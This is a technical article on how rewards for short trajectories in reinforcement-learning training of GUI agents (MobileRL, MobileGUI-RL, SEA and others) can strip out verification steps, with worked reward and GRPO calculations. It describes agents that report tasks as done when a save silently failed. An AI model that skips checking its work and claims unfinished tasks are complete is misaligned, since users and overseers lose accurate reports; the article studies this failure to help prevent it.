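# Skipped verification steps in GUI agents trained with efficiency-rewarding objectives

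## How GUI agents are trained, and what a verification step is

A GUI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks on a desktop or phone through the graphical user interface, by reading the screen and issuing clicks, taps and keystrokes. Given an instruction in ordinary language, such as "change the March figure and save the file", it works through windows and menus until it judges the job finished. Older automation tools replayed recorded scripts and broke when a button moved. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents*, that GUI agents are also useful because much business software has no programming interface, so an agent can operate it only through the screen.

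Developers build these agents from language models that accept images, and they train many of them by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward attempts more likely. Some rewards favour attempts with fewer steps, because these make the agent faster and cheaper to run. But reopening a file to see whether it saved also takes steps, and a reward for short attempts penalises that check as much as a wasted click. Agents trained with such a reward may stop checking and tell users that a task is done when it is not.

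### The agent loop and the hidden part of the machine

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets out the loop in a form that later benchmarks still use. The benchmark has 369 tasks in real desktop applications, which run inside a virtual machine. The agent receives the instruction and a screenshot, and replies with one action, written as a short piece of code that, for example, clicks at a given point, types some text or presses Ctrl+C. The virtual machine executes the action, and the agent receives a new screenshot. The agent can also reply with WAIT to let time pass, FAIL to declare the task impossible, or DONE to declare it finished.

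An attempt ends when the agent issues DONE or FAIL or reaches the step limit. Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps in their experiments. *MatToolBench* (2026), a benchmark of materials-science software, allows 50 by default, and OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives a maximum of 200 for the company's computer-using agent. The full sequence of screens and actions in an attempt is called its trajectory, and the number of steps is the trajectory's length.

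When the agent issues DONE, it is making a claim based on incomplete information. Researchers model this as a partially observable Markov decision process. At step t the machine is in some state s_t, but the agent receives only an observation o_t, usually a screenshot. It picks an action a_t, and the machine moves to a new state. Hu and colleagues count the application's memory, the network, files and databases as part of the state, and much of this does not appear in any screenshot. Because one screenshot is not enough to determine the machine's state, the agent chooses its next action based on the whole history of screens and actions so far.

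*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides the evidence about a task into three layers: the trajectory, which records what the agent attempted; the surface, which is what the interface displays now; and the persisted state, which includes files, databases and stored settings. These layers can differ, as when a document window displays an edited sentence while the file on disk still holds the old one. They can also differ within a single web page. Some tasks in *ComponentBench* (2026), a set of tests on individual interface components, count as complete only after a click on Apply, Save, OK or Confirm, so an agent can select the right filter values and see them on the screen without having applied them.

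The problem shows up even in a small spreadsheet task, where an agent must change one cell and save the file. It can finish in 10 steps, from opening the file to declaring the task done. If it also closes and reopens the file to check whether the new value is there, it needs 12.

Suppose the file is in Microsoft Excel's format and the program is LibreOffice, a free office suite. LibreOffice's help page describes a warning that appears when someone saves in a format other than OpenDocument or the chosen default. According to a reply on the LibreOffice bug tracker, the warning is on by default because other formats can lose formatting or data. When the agent presses Ctrl+S, the dialog opens, and the program writes nothing to disk until someone picks a format, although the sheet behind the dialog already shows the new figure. If the dialog opens just after the environment captures the screenshot,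 the agent does not see it. So the agent sometimes issues DONE without answering the dialog, and the file keeps its old value.

### Imitation, then reward

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the agent learns to imitate demonstrations. Developers collect trajectories from people or other models and train the agent to predict the next action at every screen. The agent learns verification steps this way only if the demonstrations contain them.

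In *ENVS*, for example, Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used demonstrations generated by a model. They searched for successful trajectories in live OSWorld machines, discarded the failures, and turned every action of the successful runs into a training example. At each step of the search, they sampled several candidate actions, followed the ones that most samples agreed on, and pruned the rest. This pruning would tend to remove checks that the model proposes only occasionally, before training begins. If a check survives, the agent learns to copy it along with everything else in the run, with no indication of whether the run succeeded because of it.

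When an agent trained by imitation makes a small mistake, it lands on a screen that the demonstrations do not cover, where it is more likely to make another. Hu and colleagues cite the standard result that, with an error rate of ε per step over H steps, the loss from this drift can grow in the worst case as H²ε, faster than the number of steps. They also argue for going beyond imitation because reinforcement learning can find shorter routes than the demonstrators took. Taking fewer steps is thus a stated benefit of reinforcement learning, even without an explicit reward for it.

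The simplest reward for the second stage is an outcome reward, which the agent receives once, at the end of an attempt, based on whether it succeeded. A program or model called the grader decides this. In OSWorld, the grader is a script written for the task, which may check the final spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. The script returns 1 for success, a fraction for partial success and 0 otherwise. It also rewards an agent for correctly declaring a task impossible. Individual actions receive no reward, and Zhou and colleagues note that a failed run often doesn't show which action was at fault.

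Whether a check can increase the reward depends on what the grader inspects. For some tasks, OSWorld's software saves the file or reopens an application after the agent finishes and before the grading script runs. When the software saves the file, an agent that forgot to save can still receive the full reward, so checking the save does not increase it.

### How GRPO assigns credit

To turn rewards into changes in the model, many GUI projects use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. The model makes a group of G attempts at the same task. The grader gives attempt i a reward r_i, and the training software computes an advantage for it:

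A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes an attempt's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The full objective also subtracts a penalty for differing from a reference model, usually the model trained by imitation.

If six of eight attempts at the spreadsheet task save the file and two leave the dialog open, rewards of 1 and 0 give a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each successful attempt then gets an advantage of about +0.58, and each failed one gets about −1.73. GRPO with an outcome reward applies an attempt's advantage to every token the model produced in it. If two of the successful attempts also close and reopen the file to check it, those extra actions get +0.58, and so does a pointless scroll in another successful attempt, because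 the formula has no term for what an individual action contributed. Training makes a check more likely only if attempts that include it succeed more often than attempts that do not.

Length has one small effect even here, because the original objective averages over the tokens of each attempt. If every step uses about the same number of tokens, each action in a successful 12-step attempt is reinforced one-sixth less than each action in a successful 10-step attempt. In failed attempts, the same averaging reduces the penalty on each action of the longer attempt.

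When all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, their rewards are identical, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Zhou and colleagues give the chance that a group contains both outcomes as 1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G, where p is the agent's success rate on the task and G is the group size. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and groups of eight, this chance is 57%, so the other 43% of groups provide no training signal. An efficiency reward, meaning any part of the training objective that favors shorter trajectories, can change this by giving the shortest attempt the highest reward in a group where every attempt succeeded.

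Some GUI training applies GRPO to single actions on recorded screens rather than to whole live attempts. Hu and colleagues describe rewards for this training that test whether a click falls inside the right box or whether the action type matches the recording. With action-matching, the model gets credit for a check only if the recording has one at the same point.

### What counts as a verification step

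A verification step, or check, is an action an agent takes only to learn whether its earlier work succeeded. The idea has roots in cognitive science. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) uses Kirsh and Maglio's (1994) distinction between pragmatic actions, which advance the task, and epistemic actions, which uncover information or make it easier to use. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its far side is an epistemic action, because it solves no part of the puzzle but helps the solver choose the next move.

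A verification step is an epistemic action that checks the result of something the agent has already done. Many other epistemic actions gather information for a choice still to be made. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a car that checks its blind spot before changing lanes. Similarly, scrolling through a menu to find the export command is search rather than verification, because the GUI agent is working out what to click next.

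In a typical check, the agent looks for evidence that its action had a lasting effect, which the screen right after the action may not provide. On a desktop, it reopens a file after saving it, or returns to a settings panel to see whether a switch stayed on. On a phone, it opens the conversation and looks for the message it just sent. After a purchase, it looks for the order number in the list of orders.

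The number of steps a check takes depends on the agent's tools. A pure GUI agent needs two steps to close and reopen a spreadsheet, while an agent that can also run commands could read the saved file in one. *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents to combine both kinds of control, instructs the agent to edit a presentation on disk and re-read it to verify. Reading the screenshot that arrives after every action takes no extra step. An agent that notices "Saved" in a status bar therefore has some evidence that the file was saved, though weaker evidence than reopening the file would give.

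Other actions in a trajectory can look much like checks. An agent that clicks Save again because the first click seemed to do nothing is trying again to change the machine's state, not to find out what that state is. *MatToolBench* offers its WAIT action for slow interfaces, and an agent that waits for a progress bar is letting the current operation finish before it acts again. A wait can happen to reveal an error, but it adds no new source of evidence, and a spreadsheet window looks the same after five seconds whether or not the file saved. The action's name is also unreliable here. In *CANDID* (2026), when a separate verifier rejects an agent's attempt to finish, the software converts the finish action into something like a wait, so a log can show a wait where the agent had meant to stop.

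When an agent asks the user for approval, it learns what the user wants but not what the machine did. In its OSWorld tests, OpenAI told the model that it had full authority to act, that the user would not be watching, and that it should not ask for confirmation. An agent can follow that instruction and still check its work by reopening every file it saves.

Checks by other software are also separate from the agent's own checks. *StateAct* (2026) describes a checker that starts when the agent tries to finish, receives only the instruction and access to the machine, and reads the saved file or the application's stored data directly. The agent takes no extra steps unless the checker sends it back to repair something.

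Graders differ in how they treat a missing check. The verifier in *CANDID* must refuse to call a task complete unless there is direct evidence that a save, a sent message or a changed setting took effect. The grading instructions in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a paper on how GUI agents recover from mistakes, divide a task into action stages and verification stages and make only the action stages compulsory. Under these instructions, the grader should not penalise an agent for omitting non-critical verification if the result is correct, or for a missing save unless the task explicitly asked for one. This is a reasonable way to judge finished work, but a training reward based on it would not reward the check when the result happened to be right.

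### Silent and visible failures

A silent failure is a failed task that the agent reports as done, with no error visible to the user. Sun and colleagues list several ways this can happen: edits stay unsaved, an operation fails without a warning, or the agent completes part of the instruction and reports that it completed all of it. In other failures, the user knows the task still needs doing because the agent issues FAIL, reaches the step limit, or reports that it could not log in.

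The unanswered dialog in the spreadsheet task causes a silent failure. The dialog is a question about formats, not an error message, and a user who has handed the job over is probably not looking at that screen anyway. The user sees only the word "done". The old figure may not be noticed until it appears in somebody else's report weeks later, and it may never be noticed at all.

If the agent closes and reopens the file, it finds the old value or runs into the dialog on the way. It can then answer the dialog and save again, which takes the run past 12 steps, or report the problem so that the failure is visible. The check does not catch a misread instruction, because an agent that edited the wrong cell will reopen the file and find its wrong edit saved. When the first save works, the 10-step and 12-step agents produce identical files, so a grader that inspects only the file gives both the same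 score.

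## Published training recipes that reward short trajectories

If two agents complete the same task, one in 12 steps with a check of its work and the other in 10 steps without one, an efficiency reward favours the agent that skipped the check. Some researchers create this preference by lowering the reward for successful attempts that take longer. Others leave the reward unchanged and train on the shortest successful attempts.

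Rewarding speed is an older idea than GUI agents based on language models. MiniWoB, a set of small web-page tasks released with the World of Bits platform in 2017, could reduce the reward for a solved task as time passed, so faster solutions earned more. Recent recipes count steps instead of seconds. *UI-S1* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses 92 tasks from MiniWoB's successor, MiniWoB++, but only to test a finished agent, and it scores only whether the agent succeeded.

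### Rewards that fall as attempts get longer

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MobileRL*, train agents for Android phones with a version of GRPO that includes what they call a shortest-path reward adjustment. The agent makes 16 attempts at each task. Attempt i takes T_i steps, and T_min is the length of the shortest successful attempt at that task. The reward is

R_i = r_i × (1 − α × (T_i − T_min) / T_i)

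Here r_i is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and α, which is above 0 and at most 1, sets the strength of the penalty. Xu and colleagues used the maximum, 1.0, which makes the reward for a successful attempt T_min / T_i. The shortest success gets 1, and a success that takes twice as long gets 0.5. A failed attempt gets 0 at any length, so the agent gains nothing by giving up early. The efficiency reward is therefore success-gated, meaning it applies only to attempts that the grader accepts.

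In the spreadsheet task, the 10-step attempt would earn 1 and the 12-step attempt would earn 10/12, or about 0.83. GRPO magnifies this small gap because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose all 16 attempts succeed and four of them reopen the file to check it. Those four get an advantage of −1.73, and the other 12 get +0.58. These are the same advantages as in the earlier example, where a quarter of the attempts left the file unsaved. So in a group without failures, training discourages the check as strongly as it would discourage a failed save. A smaller α would not help, because the division cancels it out.

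The penalty for the check is smaller when some attempts in the group fail, because their zero rewards widen the spread of rewards. There is no penalty if every successful attempt includes the check, because T_min then includes it too.

Xu and colleagues say they made the adjustment partly because phone users prefer shorter interactions. They also argue that equal rewards for all successes bias training toward long attempts, because a long attempt contributes more terms to the gradient (the calculation that determines how training changes the model). Their published formula doesn't fit this argument well. Like the original GRPO objective, it averages within each attempt first, so a 10-step success and a 12-step success get the same total weight.

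A formula that averages over the whole group of trajectories at once would give longer trajectories extra weight because they contain more tokens. *MobileGUI-RL* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula of this kind. Researchers can remove this bias without rewarding short trajectories. For example, *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents rather than GUI agents, averages within each trajectory first.

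Shi and colleagues also train phone agents, with a reward that has one formula for success and another for failure. For an attempt of n steps:

success: R = r_base × clip(e^(−λn), α_min, α_max)

failure: R = −β_max × (1 − n / T_max)

The clip function keeps the exponential between a lower and an upper bound, λ sets the exponential's decay rate, and T_max is the step limit. The paper gives no values for λ, the bounds or β_max. It gives T_max as 25 in the main text but 15 in an appendix.

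Each extra step in a successful attempt multiplies the reward by e^(−λ), unless the exponential is outside the bounds, in which case extra steps don't change the reward. Shi and colleagues want shorter trajectories because long ones are more trouble for users and leave more chances for errors to compound.

They also wanted the agent to keep learning from groups in which every attempt succeeds. They used groups of eight attempts for their smaller model and four for their larger one. With a plain outcome reward, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would get no training signal from 66% of groups of four. The decay provides a signal in those groups, but the rewards there differ only by trajectory length, so it can only teach the agent to produce shorter trajectories.

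The failure formula does the opposite, penalizing shorter attempts more. Shi and colleagues added it because agents with sparse rewards often learn to quit hard tasks early. With a limit of 25 steps, an agent that ends a failed attempt after 10 steps loses 0.60 × β_max, and one that ends it after 12 loses 0.52 × β_max. An agent that wrongly declares a task done therefore scores below zero, rather than exactly zero as in MobileRL, which gives it some reason to check that the task is done first.

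The formula depends only on the grader's verdict and the number of steps, so the penalty is the same whether the agent's last action declares success or failure. If an agent reopens the file, finds the old value and reports that it could not save, it gets the same reward as an agent that fails in the same number of steps and reports success. MobileRL also gives both agents zero reward. Neither recipe rewards an agent for finding and reporting a failure that would otherwise go unnoticed.

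*ToolCUA* (2026) applies a length reward to desktop agents that can combine clicks with calls to software tools. An attempt shorter than its group's average gets a bonus proportional to the share of steps it saved. For longer attempts, the reward decays exponentially with length. The stated aim is to stop agents from using many GUI operations where a single tool call would do.

The reward compares each attempt's length with an average, so the penalty for a check depends on how many other attempts include one. If 12 of 16 attempts include a check and take 12 steps, and the other four skip it and take 10, the average is 11.5 and an attempt with a check is only half a step above it. If only four attempts include a check, the average falls to 10.5 and those attempts are 1.5 steps above it. A reward like this might also lead agents to use tools for shorter checks instead of skipping them.

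### What the comparisons measured

Both phone papers include ablations, in which researchers retrain the agent without one component and compare the results. Both papers use AndroidWorld, a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps.

Xu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter agent solved 71.1% of the tasks with the shortest-path adjustment and 69.1% without it, averaged over three runs. The difference is a little more than two tasks. It was larger without experience replay, a component that stores good attempts and trains on them again. The agent then solved 63.6% with the adjustment and 58.5% without it. The gain became noticeable after about 60 training steps, which Xu and colleagues think is because attempts otherwise grow too long.

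The two components also reinforce each other. Replay stores the attempts with the highest advantages, which are the shortest among successful attempts at the same task. So if a check makes a successful attempt longer, the agent is less likely to train on that attempt again.

In these results, the length penalty did not lower the agent's overall accuracy on AndroidWorld. But the two-point gain is a net figure, so the penalty could have removed some useful checks and still raised accuracy by stopping the agent from navigating menus unnecessarily.

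Xu and colleagues also compared the two agents task by task and counted how often each used fewer steps. The agent trained with the adjustment did so more often at every level of task complexity, and also when tasks were grouped by whether both agents, only one or neither solved them. These counts don't show how many steps the agent saved.

The result on failed tasks is surprising because the formula does not reward short failures. The agent seems to have learned to take fewer steps on tasks it can solve and carried this over to the others. This could make silent failures more common. An attempt that reaches the step limit fails visibly, but one that stops earlier was usually ended by the agent, so shorter failures may mean that it more often declares a failed task done. It might also just be repeating fewer useless taps before ending in the same way. Xu and colleagues do not report how the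 failed attempts ended.

MobileGUI-RL reports a larger gain. With the full reward, its agents solved 30.0% of AndroidWorld tasks at 7 billion parameters and 44.8% at 32 billion. With a binary outcome reward, they solved 23.5% and 35.5%, only slightly more than the 22.0% and 31.5% the same models solved before this training.

The comparison replaces the whole composite reward with a binary one, which removes both the decay on successful attempts and the penalty for early failure. Shi and colleagues attribute the gain to the decay, but it could come mostly from the penalty, which makes agents persist, or from unequal rewards in groups that would otherwise provide no training signal. To isolate the decay, they would have needed to test a version that kept the failure penalty and gave every success the same reward.

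They also report success rates but no trajectory lengths, so their results don't show whether the agents became faster. In the one example they illustrate, training made the agent do more. The task was to create a 30-minute calendar event with a description. Before training, the agent left out the description and did not set the end time. After training, it added the description and set the end time. A success-gated reward can lengthen attempts this way when the grader detects missing work, but it does not lead the agent to add checks that leave the result unchanged.

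### Choosing short attempts as training data

Researchers can also favour short trajectories before they calculate any reward. *Evolving in Tasks* (Cheng, Huo and colleagues, 2025) describes SEA, a desktop agent built from the GUI model UI-TARS-1.5-7B. That model attempts each training task several times, and a program written for the task discards the failures. Cheng and colleagues prioritise the successful attempt with the fewest steps. A second model then removes steps that it judges "redundant or erroneous".

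This kind of selection can discourage checks much more strongly than a length penalty. Suppose eight attempts at the spreadsheet task succeed, each with an even chance of including the check, and are otherwise equally long. The shortest attempt includes the check only if all eight do, which has a 1 in 256 chance. MobileRL keeps a successful attempt with a check in the training data with a lower reward, whereas this selection removes it, so the agent never learns from it.

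The model that removes redundant steps could remove checks that survive the selection. It assesses whether a step worked using the screenshots before and after it and the agent's reasoning and action. Cheng and colleagues do not explain how the model should treat a step that only inspects something. If an agent reopens a file to confirm that it saved, and it did, the step changes nothing about the task, so the model could reasonably label it redundant.

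SEA then learns step by step, receiving a reward when the result of its action matches the recorded one, but not for a check that the recording no longer contains. As training continues, SEA gradually takes over from the original model in generating new attempts. Each round then selects the shortest attempts of an agent that has already learned from short ones, so a check that became rare in one round is even less likely to remain after the next.

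Cheng and colleagues did not compare selecting the shortest successful attempts with selecting successful attempts at random, so their results don't show whether preferring short attempts helped. In their own tests on OSWorld, the original model solved 24.9% of tasks and SEA solved 27.6%, before two later additions raised it to 30.1%. The first gain combines the effects of new tasks, data selection, step filtering and reinforcement learning.

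Other teams remove specific patterns instead of minimising length. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's Venus Team, describes rules for cleaning web data that delete redundant waits, back-and-forth scrolling and cyclic action patterns, but keep mistakes from which the agent recovered. A check can look like a cycle, because the agent leaves a page, looks at something and comes back. The description is too general to tell whether the rules would delete such checks.

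The same team uses a model to label individual steps as correct, exploratory, ineffective or incorrect. The model can label an action incorrect if it "continues after completion". Reopening a file to check it after a successful save could fit that description. The model assigns the label before the action runs, based on the current screenshot, the agent's reasoning and the goal, so the label can't reflect whether the check would have found a problem.

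### Discount factors and step limits

A standard way to favour early rewards in reinforcement learning is to multiply each reward by a discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for every step before it. If an attempt of T steps earns a single reward R at the end, that reward is worth γ^(T−1) × R at the first step. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, a success is worth 0.914 after 10 steps and 0.895 after 12. The exponential decay in MobileGUI-RL has the same effect as a discount factor of e^(−λ), apart from the bounds.

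Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, which makes a correct final answer worth the same at any length. They describe lower values as a largely unexplored way to shorten outputs. Their survey covers language models in general, and the steps in their formula are tokens rather than clicks.

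UI-S1 does have a discount factor, and a low one, 0.5, but it does not reward short trajectories. During its reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't operate a live phone. It works through an expert's recorded demonstration and predicts the next action at each screen. For each prediction it can earn 0.1 for the right format, 0.4 for the right type of action and 0.5 for an exact match. Lu and colleagues then calculate the value of the action at step t as

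R_t = r_t + γ × r_(t+1) + γ² × r_(t+2) + …

and stop the sum at the first action that differs from the demonstration. Every further match makes the sum larger. A correct action that two more correct actions follow is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 1.75, and with a long run of correct actions the value approaches 2. The discount factor here controls how much credit an action gets for what comes after it. If the agent instead received one final reward with the same factor, two extra steps would cut the value at the first step by three quarters.

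As with other action-matching rewards, a check that the expert did not make counts as a mismatch. In the final configuration, the training software replaces the first mismatched action with the expert's and ends the attempt at the second mismatch.

When Lu and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so that each action earned only its immediate reward, the agent completed 11.2% of the recorded test tasks, compared with 15.4% at γ = 0.5 with otherwise identical settings. They also found that imitation followed by their reinforcement learning reduced the average number of steps on AndroidWorld, which they credit to better planning and fewer redundant actions. Trajectories can thus get shorter even when the reward does not favor short ones, which makes it harder to attribute a missing check to a particular length term.

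A step limit also favors short trajectories, even when the reward depends only on the outcome. An attempt that reaches the limit before completing the task counts as a failure, so a check early in a long task can lose the agent the whole reward. A 12-step task would leave 38 steps to spare under MobileRL's training limit of 50, but only three under the limit of 15 in MobileGUI-RL's appendix. Yang and colleagues describe a stricter version for written reasoning, called ThinkPrune, which gives zero reward to any response over a token limit and lowers that limit over successive rounds of training.

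### How common length rewards are

Several GUI recipes from 2026 treat length differently. *SeekJudge* (2026) scores every step and uses the average score as part of the reward. It uses an average rather than a sum so that an agent can't increase its reward just by taking more steps. Checking steps can still raise or lower the average, depending on how the scoring instructions treat them. If 10 steps score 0.9 each, adding two checking steps that score 0.5 each lowers the average to 0.83, while adding two that score 1.0 each raises it to 0.92.

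*SOLAR-RL* (2026) also reports a length term, the ratio of the trajectory's length to that of an expert trajectory. The ratio measures progress through the task, and its stated purpose is to encourage complete, high-quality trajectories, which is a different aim from rewarding the shortest route.

The *UI-Venus-1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes the Venus Team's earlier model, which first learns from rewards for correct format and for matching recorded actions, with no length term at this stage. The team noticed that accuracy on individual steps kept rising during this training while success on whole tasks peaked and then fell, so it added a stage of live practice with rewards for whole trajectories. For UI-Venus-2, the team describes step-level training followed by distillation from several specialised models into the final one, and mentions no length reward for either stage.

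MobileRL, MobileGUI-RL and ToolCUA reward short trajectories directly, and SEA favours them through its training data. These examples show that some phone and desktop agents are trained this way, but they don't show what share of GUI agents are, because a search for length rewards turns up papers that use them and companies that sell agents don't have to publish their reward formulas.

None of the papers on MobileRL, MobileGUI-RL, SEA and UI-S1 counts verification steps before and after training or reports how often an agent declares a failed task done. The closest evidence is a case study in the MobileRL paper, where three agents had to create a weekly calendar event from 14:00 to 15:00. An agent trained only by imitation set the end time to 16:00 and, according to Xu and colleagues, "executed redundant checks". They took this as a sign that it understood the task poorly. The fully trained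 agent created the event correctly without redundant operations.

The description may be fair in this case, since the checks did not lead the agent to correct the time. But the fully trained agent had also gone through another round of imitation training with written reasoning, and the rest of MobileRL's training, so the case study doesn't show that the length penalty removed the checks. It also doesn't show what the agent would have done if the app had failed to save the event.

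## Theory: when a check is worth its steps under each reward

An agent rewarded for short trajectories can still earn more by checking its work. A check adds steps, which lowers the reward, but it can also rescue an attempt that would otherwise fail and earn nothing. Checks are more useful when the agent makes errors more often, so each reward has a break-even error rate. Checking raises the average reward above that rate and lowers it below.

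In the spreadsheet task, let p be the probability that the save fails without the agent noticing. Assume for now that a check finds every failed save, repairing one takes no extra steps, and the grader rejects every attempt that leaves the old value in the file. An agent that never checks then takes 10 steps and succeeds with probability 1 − p, while an agent that always checks takes 12 steps and always succeeds.

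### Break-even error rates

The simplest efficiency reward is a step penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount c for every step. If a success is worth 1 and a failure 0, the average rewards are

without the check: (1 − p) − 10c

with the check: 1 − 12c

Checking is better when p is greater than 2c. With a penalty of 0.01 per step, the break-even error rate is 2%.

With a discount factor γ, the average values at the first step are (1 − p) × γ⁹ without the check and γ¹¹ with it. Checking is better when p exceeds 1 − γ², which is 9.75% for γ = 0.95. The two extra steps reduce the value of every success, a loss that *ProCredit* (2026) calls a length tax.

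MobileRL's formula at full strength gives a success a reward of T_min / T_i. If the shortest success takes 10 steps, the agent that skips the check receives 1 − p on average, and the agent that checks receives 10/12. The two are equal when the failure rate is 1/6, or 16.7%. An agent whose saves fail 5% of the time would therefore gain from checking under the step penalty and lose from it under the other two rewards.

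Under the step penalty and the discount factor, the break-even rate for a two-step check is the same for tasks of any length, but under MobileRL's reward it depends on the length. If the task takes n steps without the check and no successful run is shorter, MobileRL's rate is 2 / (n + 2). This is 29% for a five-step task and 4.8% for a 40-step task, so checks are hardest to justify in short tasks. The rate is also proportional to the strength α, and falls to 1.7% for the 10-step task at α = 0.1.

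Real checks miss some errors, and repairs take steps. Suppose the agent finds and repairs a share d of the failed saves, and that each repair takes r steps. The check then rescues an attempt with probability p × d, and the rescued attempt takes 12 + r steps. Under MobileRL's formula at full strength, checking is better when

p × d × 10 / (12 + r) > (1 − p) / 6

The left side is the reward gained from the attempts the check rescues, and the right side is the reward lost by checking attempts that would have succeeded anyway. The table compares the perfect check with one that rescues 80% of failed saves and needs three steps for each rescue: retyping the figure, saving again and answering the dialog.

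| Reward | Perfect check, free repair | 80% of failed saves rescued, three repair steps |
|---|---|---|
| Step penalty of 0.01 | 2% | 2.6% |
| Discount factor of 0.95 | 9.75% | 13.6% |
| MobileRL's formula, full strength | 16.7% | 23.8% |

False alarms would raise these rates further, because the agent would spend repair steps on a file that was fine.

An efficiency reward could still teach an agent to check selectively. LibreOffice shows its format dialog for Excel files but not for its own format, so saves might fail 20% of the time for Excel files and 1% for the others. If the check were perfect, the best policy under MobileRL's formula would reopen the Excel files to check them and skip the check for the others. To learn this, the agent has to recognise the risky cases, and training has to respond to the average reward.

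### The case for discounting

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, argue for using a discount factor to train agents that answer questions by searching the web. With a plain outcome reward, an agent that finds the answer in five well-chosen steps earns the same as one that wanders for 20 steps before finding it. They argue that the first deserves more, because every interaction costs money and makes the user wait. Discounting gives it more without a separate length term, and the discount factor sets how strongly the reward favours speed.

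Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.995, so the action at step t of a successful attempt with T steps earns 0.995^(T − t). The third action earns 0.990 in a five-step success and 0.918 in a 20-step one. They expect this difference to discourage repeated searches, returns to ideas the agent has already explored, and browsing that doesn't help answer the question.

Their results fit this expectation. The agent trained with discounting took 18.04 turns on average, 5.7% fewer than the 19.13 for the same method without it. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 49.1% with discounting and 48.3% without, although accuracy with discounting was slightly lower on two of the six.

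This is a good argument against wandering, but the formula penalises checking in the same way. Reopening a correctly saved file adds two steps and changes nothing, just like a repeated search. The discount of 0.995 is mild, though. A perfect two-step check breaks even at an error rate of only 1%, so the average reward would favour many checks that it would not favour with a discount of 0.95.

Chen and colleagues also normalise rewards across all the steps of all the attempts at a question. In a spreadsheet example with eight successful attempts, four of which include the check, the first action of the check would get an advantage of about +0.9, while declaring the task done at the same point would get about +1.6. Training would reinforce both actions, but they are alternatives at the same step, so the larger advantage for declaring the task done would still make checking less likely.

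### Step limits and clipped decay

With an outcome reward and a step limit, a check doesn't lower the reward while there are steps to spare, so it is worthwhile at any error rate above zero. Near the limit, the error rate needed to justify a check can be high.

Suppose the work takes between 10 and 14 steps, each length equally likely, and the limit is 15. A two-step check pushes the 14-step attempts over the limit, so a fifth of attempts fail. Even if repairs take no steps, checking is worthwhile only when more than 20% of saves fail. If a repair takes three steps, only the 10-step attempts have time for both the check and the repair, so the limit cuts off most attempts in which the check finds a failed save. The break-even failure rate then rises to 50%.

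An agent that tracks its steps could avoid some of this by checking only when it has enough steps left. Developers can also reduce the penalty for hitting the limit. *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a small coding agent from Microsoft Research, uses a reward of 0.5 for an attempt that solves the task but hits a limit. In the example with free repairs, this rule would halve the break-even rate to 10%.

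An agent can be given a higher turn limit in use than it had in training. Chen and colleagues trained an agent with a maximum of 32 turns, partly to make it search concisely, and then tested it with up to 2,048. It used about 80 turns on average at the highest setting, so the tight limit had not fixed the length of its searches. This result does not show whether an agent would also resume checks it had dropped under a tight limit, because a search continues until the agent has an answer, whereas a check comes after the agent already believes it has finished.

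Under MobileGUI-RL's bounded decay, how much a check lowers the reward depends on the length of the task. If the reward falls by 5% per step to a lower bound of 0.5, it reaches that bound after 14 steps. A check therefore lowers the reward in a 10-step task but not in a 20-step task.

Shi and colleagues also penalize early failure, which strengthens the case for checking. Suppose a success is worth 1 before the decay, the largest failure penalty is also 1, and the step limit is 25. A failed 10-step attempt then earns −0.6 instead of 0. With the same 5% decay, the break-even error rate falls from 9.75% to 4.9%. All of these values except the step limit are only examples.

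### What GRPO changes

These break-even rates assume that training follows the average reward. GRPO does not, because it divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns even a tiny length penalty into a full-sized signal when every attempt in a group succeeds. Whether training favors the check then depends on how often such groups occur compared with groups in which a missing check causes a failure.

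Suppose a group of eight attempts at the spreadsheet task has four with a perfect check and four without. Saves fail 5% of the time, and the reward is MobileRL's formula with α = 0.1, a tenth of the value Xu and colleagues used. An attempt with the check earns 1 − 0.1 × 2/12, or 0.983. An attempt without it earns 1 if the save works and 0 if it fails, which averages 0.95, so the raw reward favours checking.

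But all four unchecked saves succeed in 0.95⁴, or 81%, of groups. The table gives the average advantage of each kind of attempt.

| Failures among the four unchecked attempts | Share of groups | With the check | Without the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| One | 17.1% | +0.36 | −0.36 |
| Two | 1.4% | +0.56 | −0.56 |
| Three or four | 0.05% | +0.77 | −0.77 |

The average advantage, weighted by how often each case occurs, is −0.75 for attempts with the check and +0.75 for attempts without it. Training would therefore make the agent check less, even though checking earns more reward.

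This happens because the division keeps the order of the attempts but loses most of the information about how far apart they are. In a group without failures, the check lowers the reward by 0.017, and GRPO turns this into a gap of 2 between checked and unchecked attempts. In a group with one failure, the failed save lowers the reward by a whole point, but the gap between that attempt and an unchecked success is only about 3, so a loss 60 times as large produces a gap about one and a half times as large.

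With this mixture of attempts, saves would have to fail about 25% of the time before the average advantage favoured checking, compared with 1.7% for the raw reward. Reducing α to 0.001 leaves this threshold at about 25%. The signal against checking disappears only when α is exactly zero, because all successful attempts then earn the same reward. At full strength, the threshold is about 30%, so an agent trained this way would not learn to check even the Excel files whose saves fail 20% of the time.

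The figure also depends on how common the check already is. If seven of the eight attempts include the check, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65 when its save works and −2.65 when its save fails. Training would then favour skipping the check as long as fewer than half of the saves failed.

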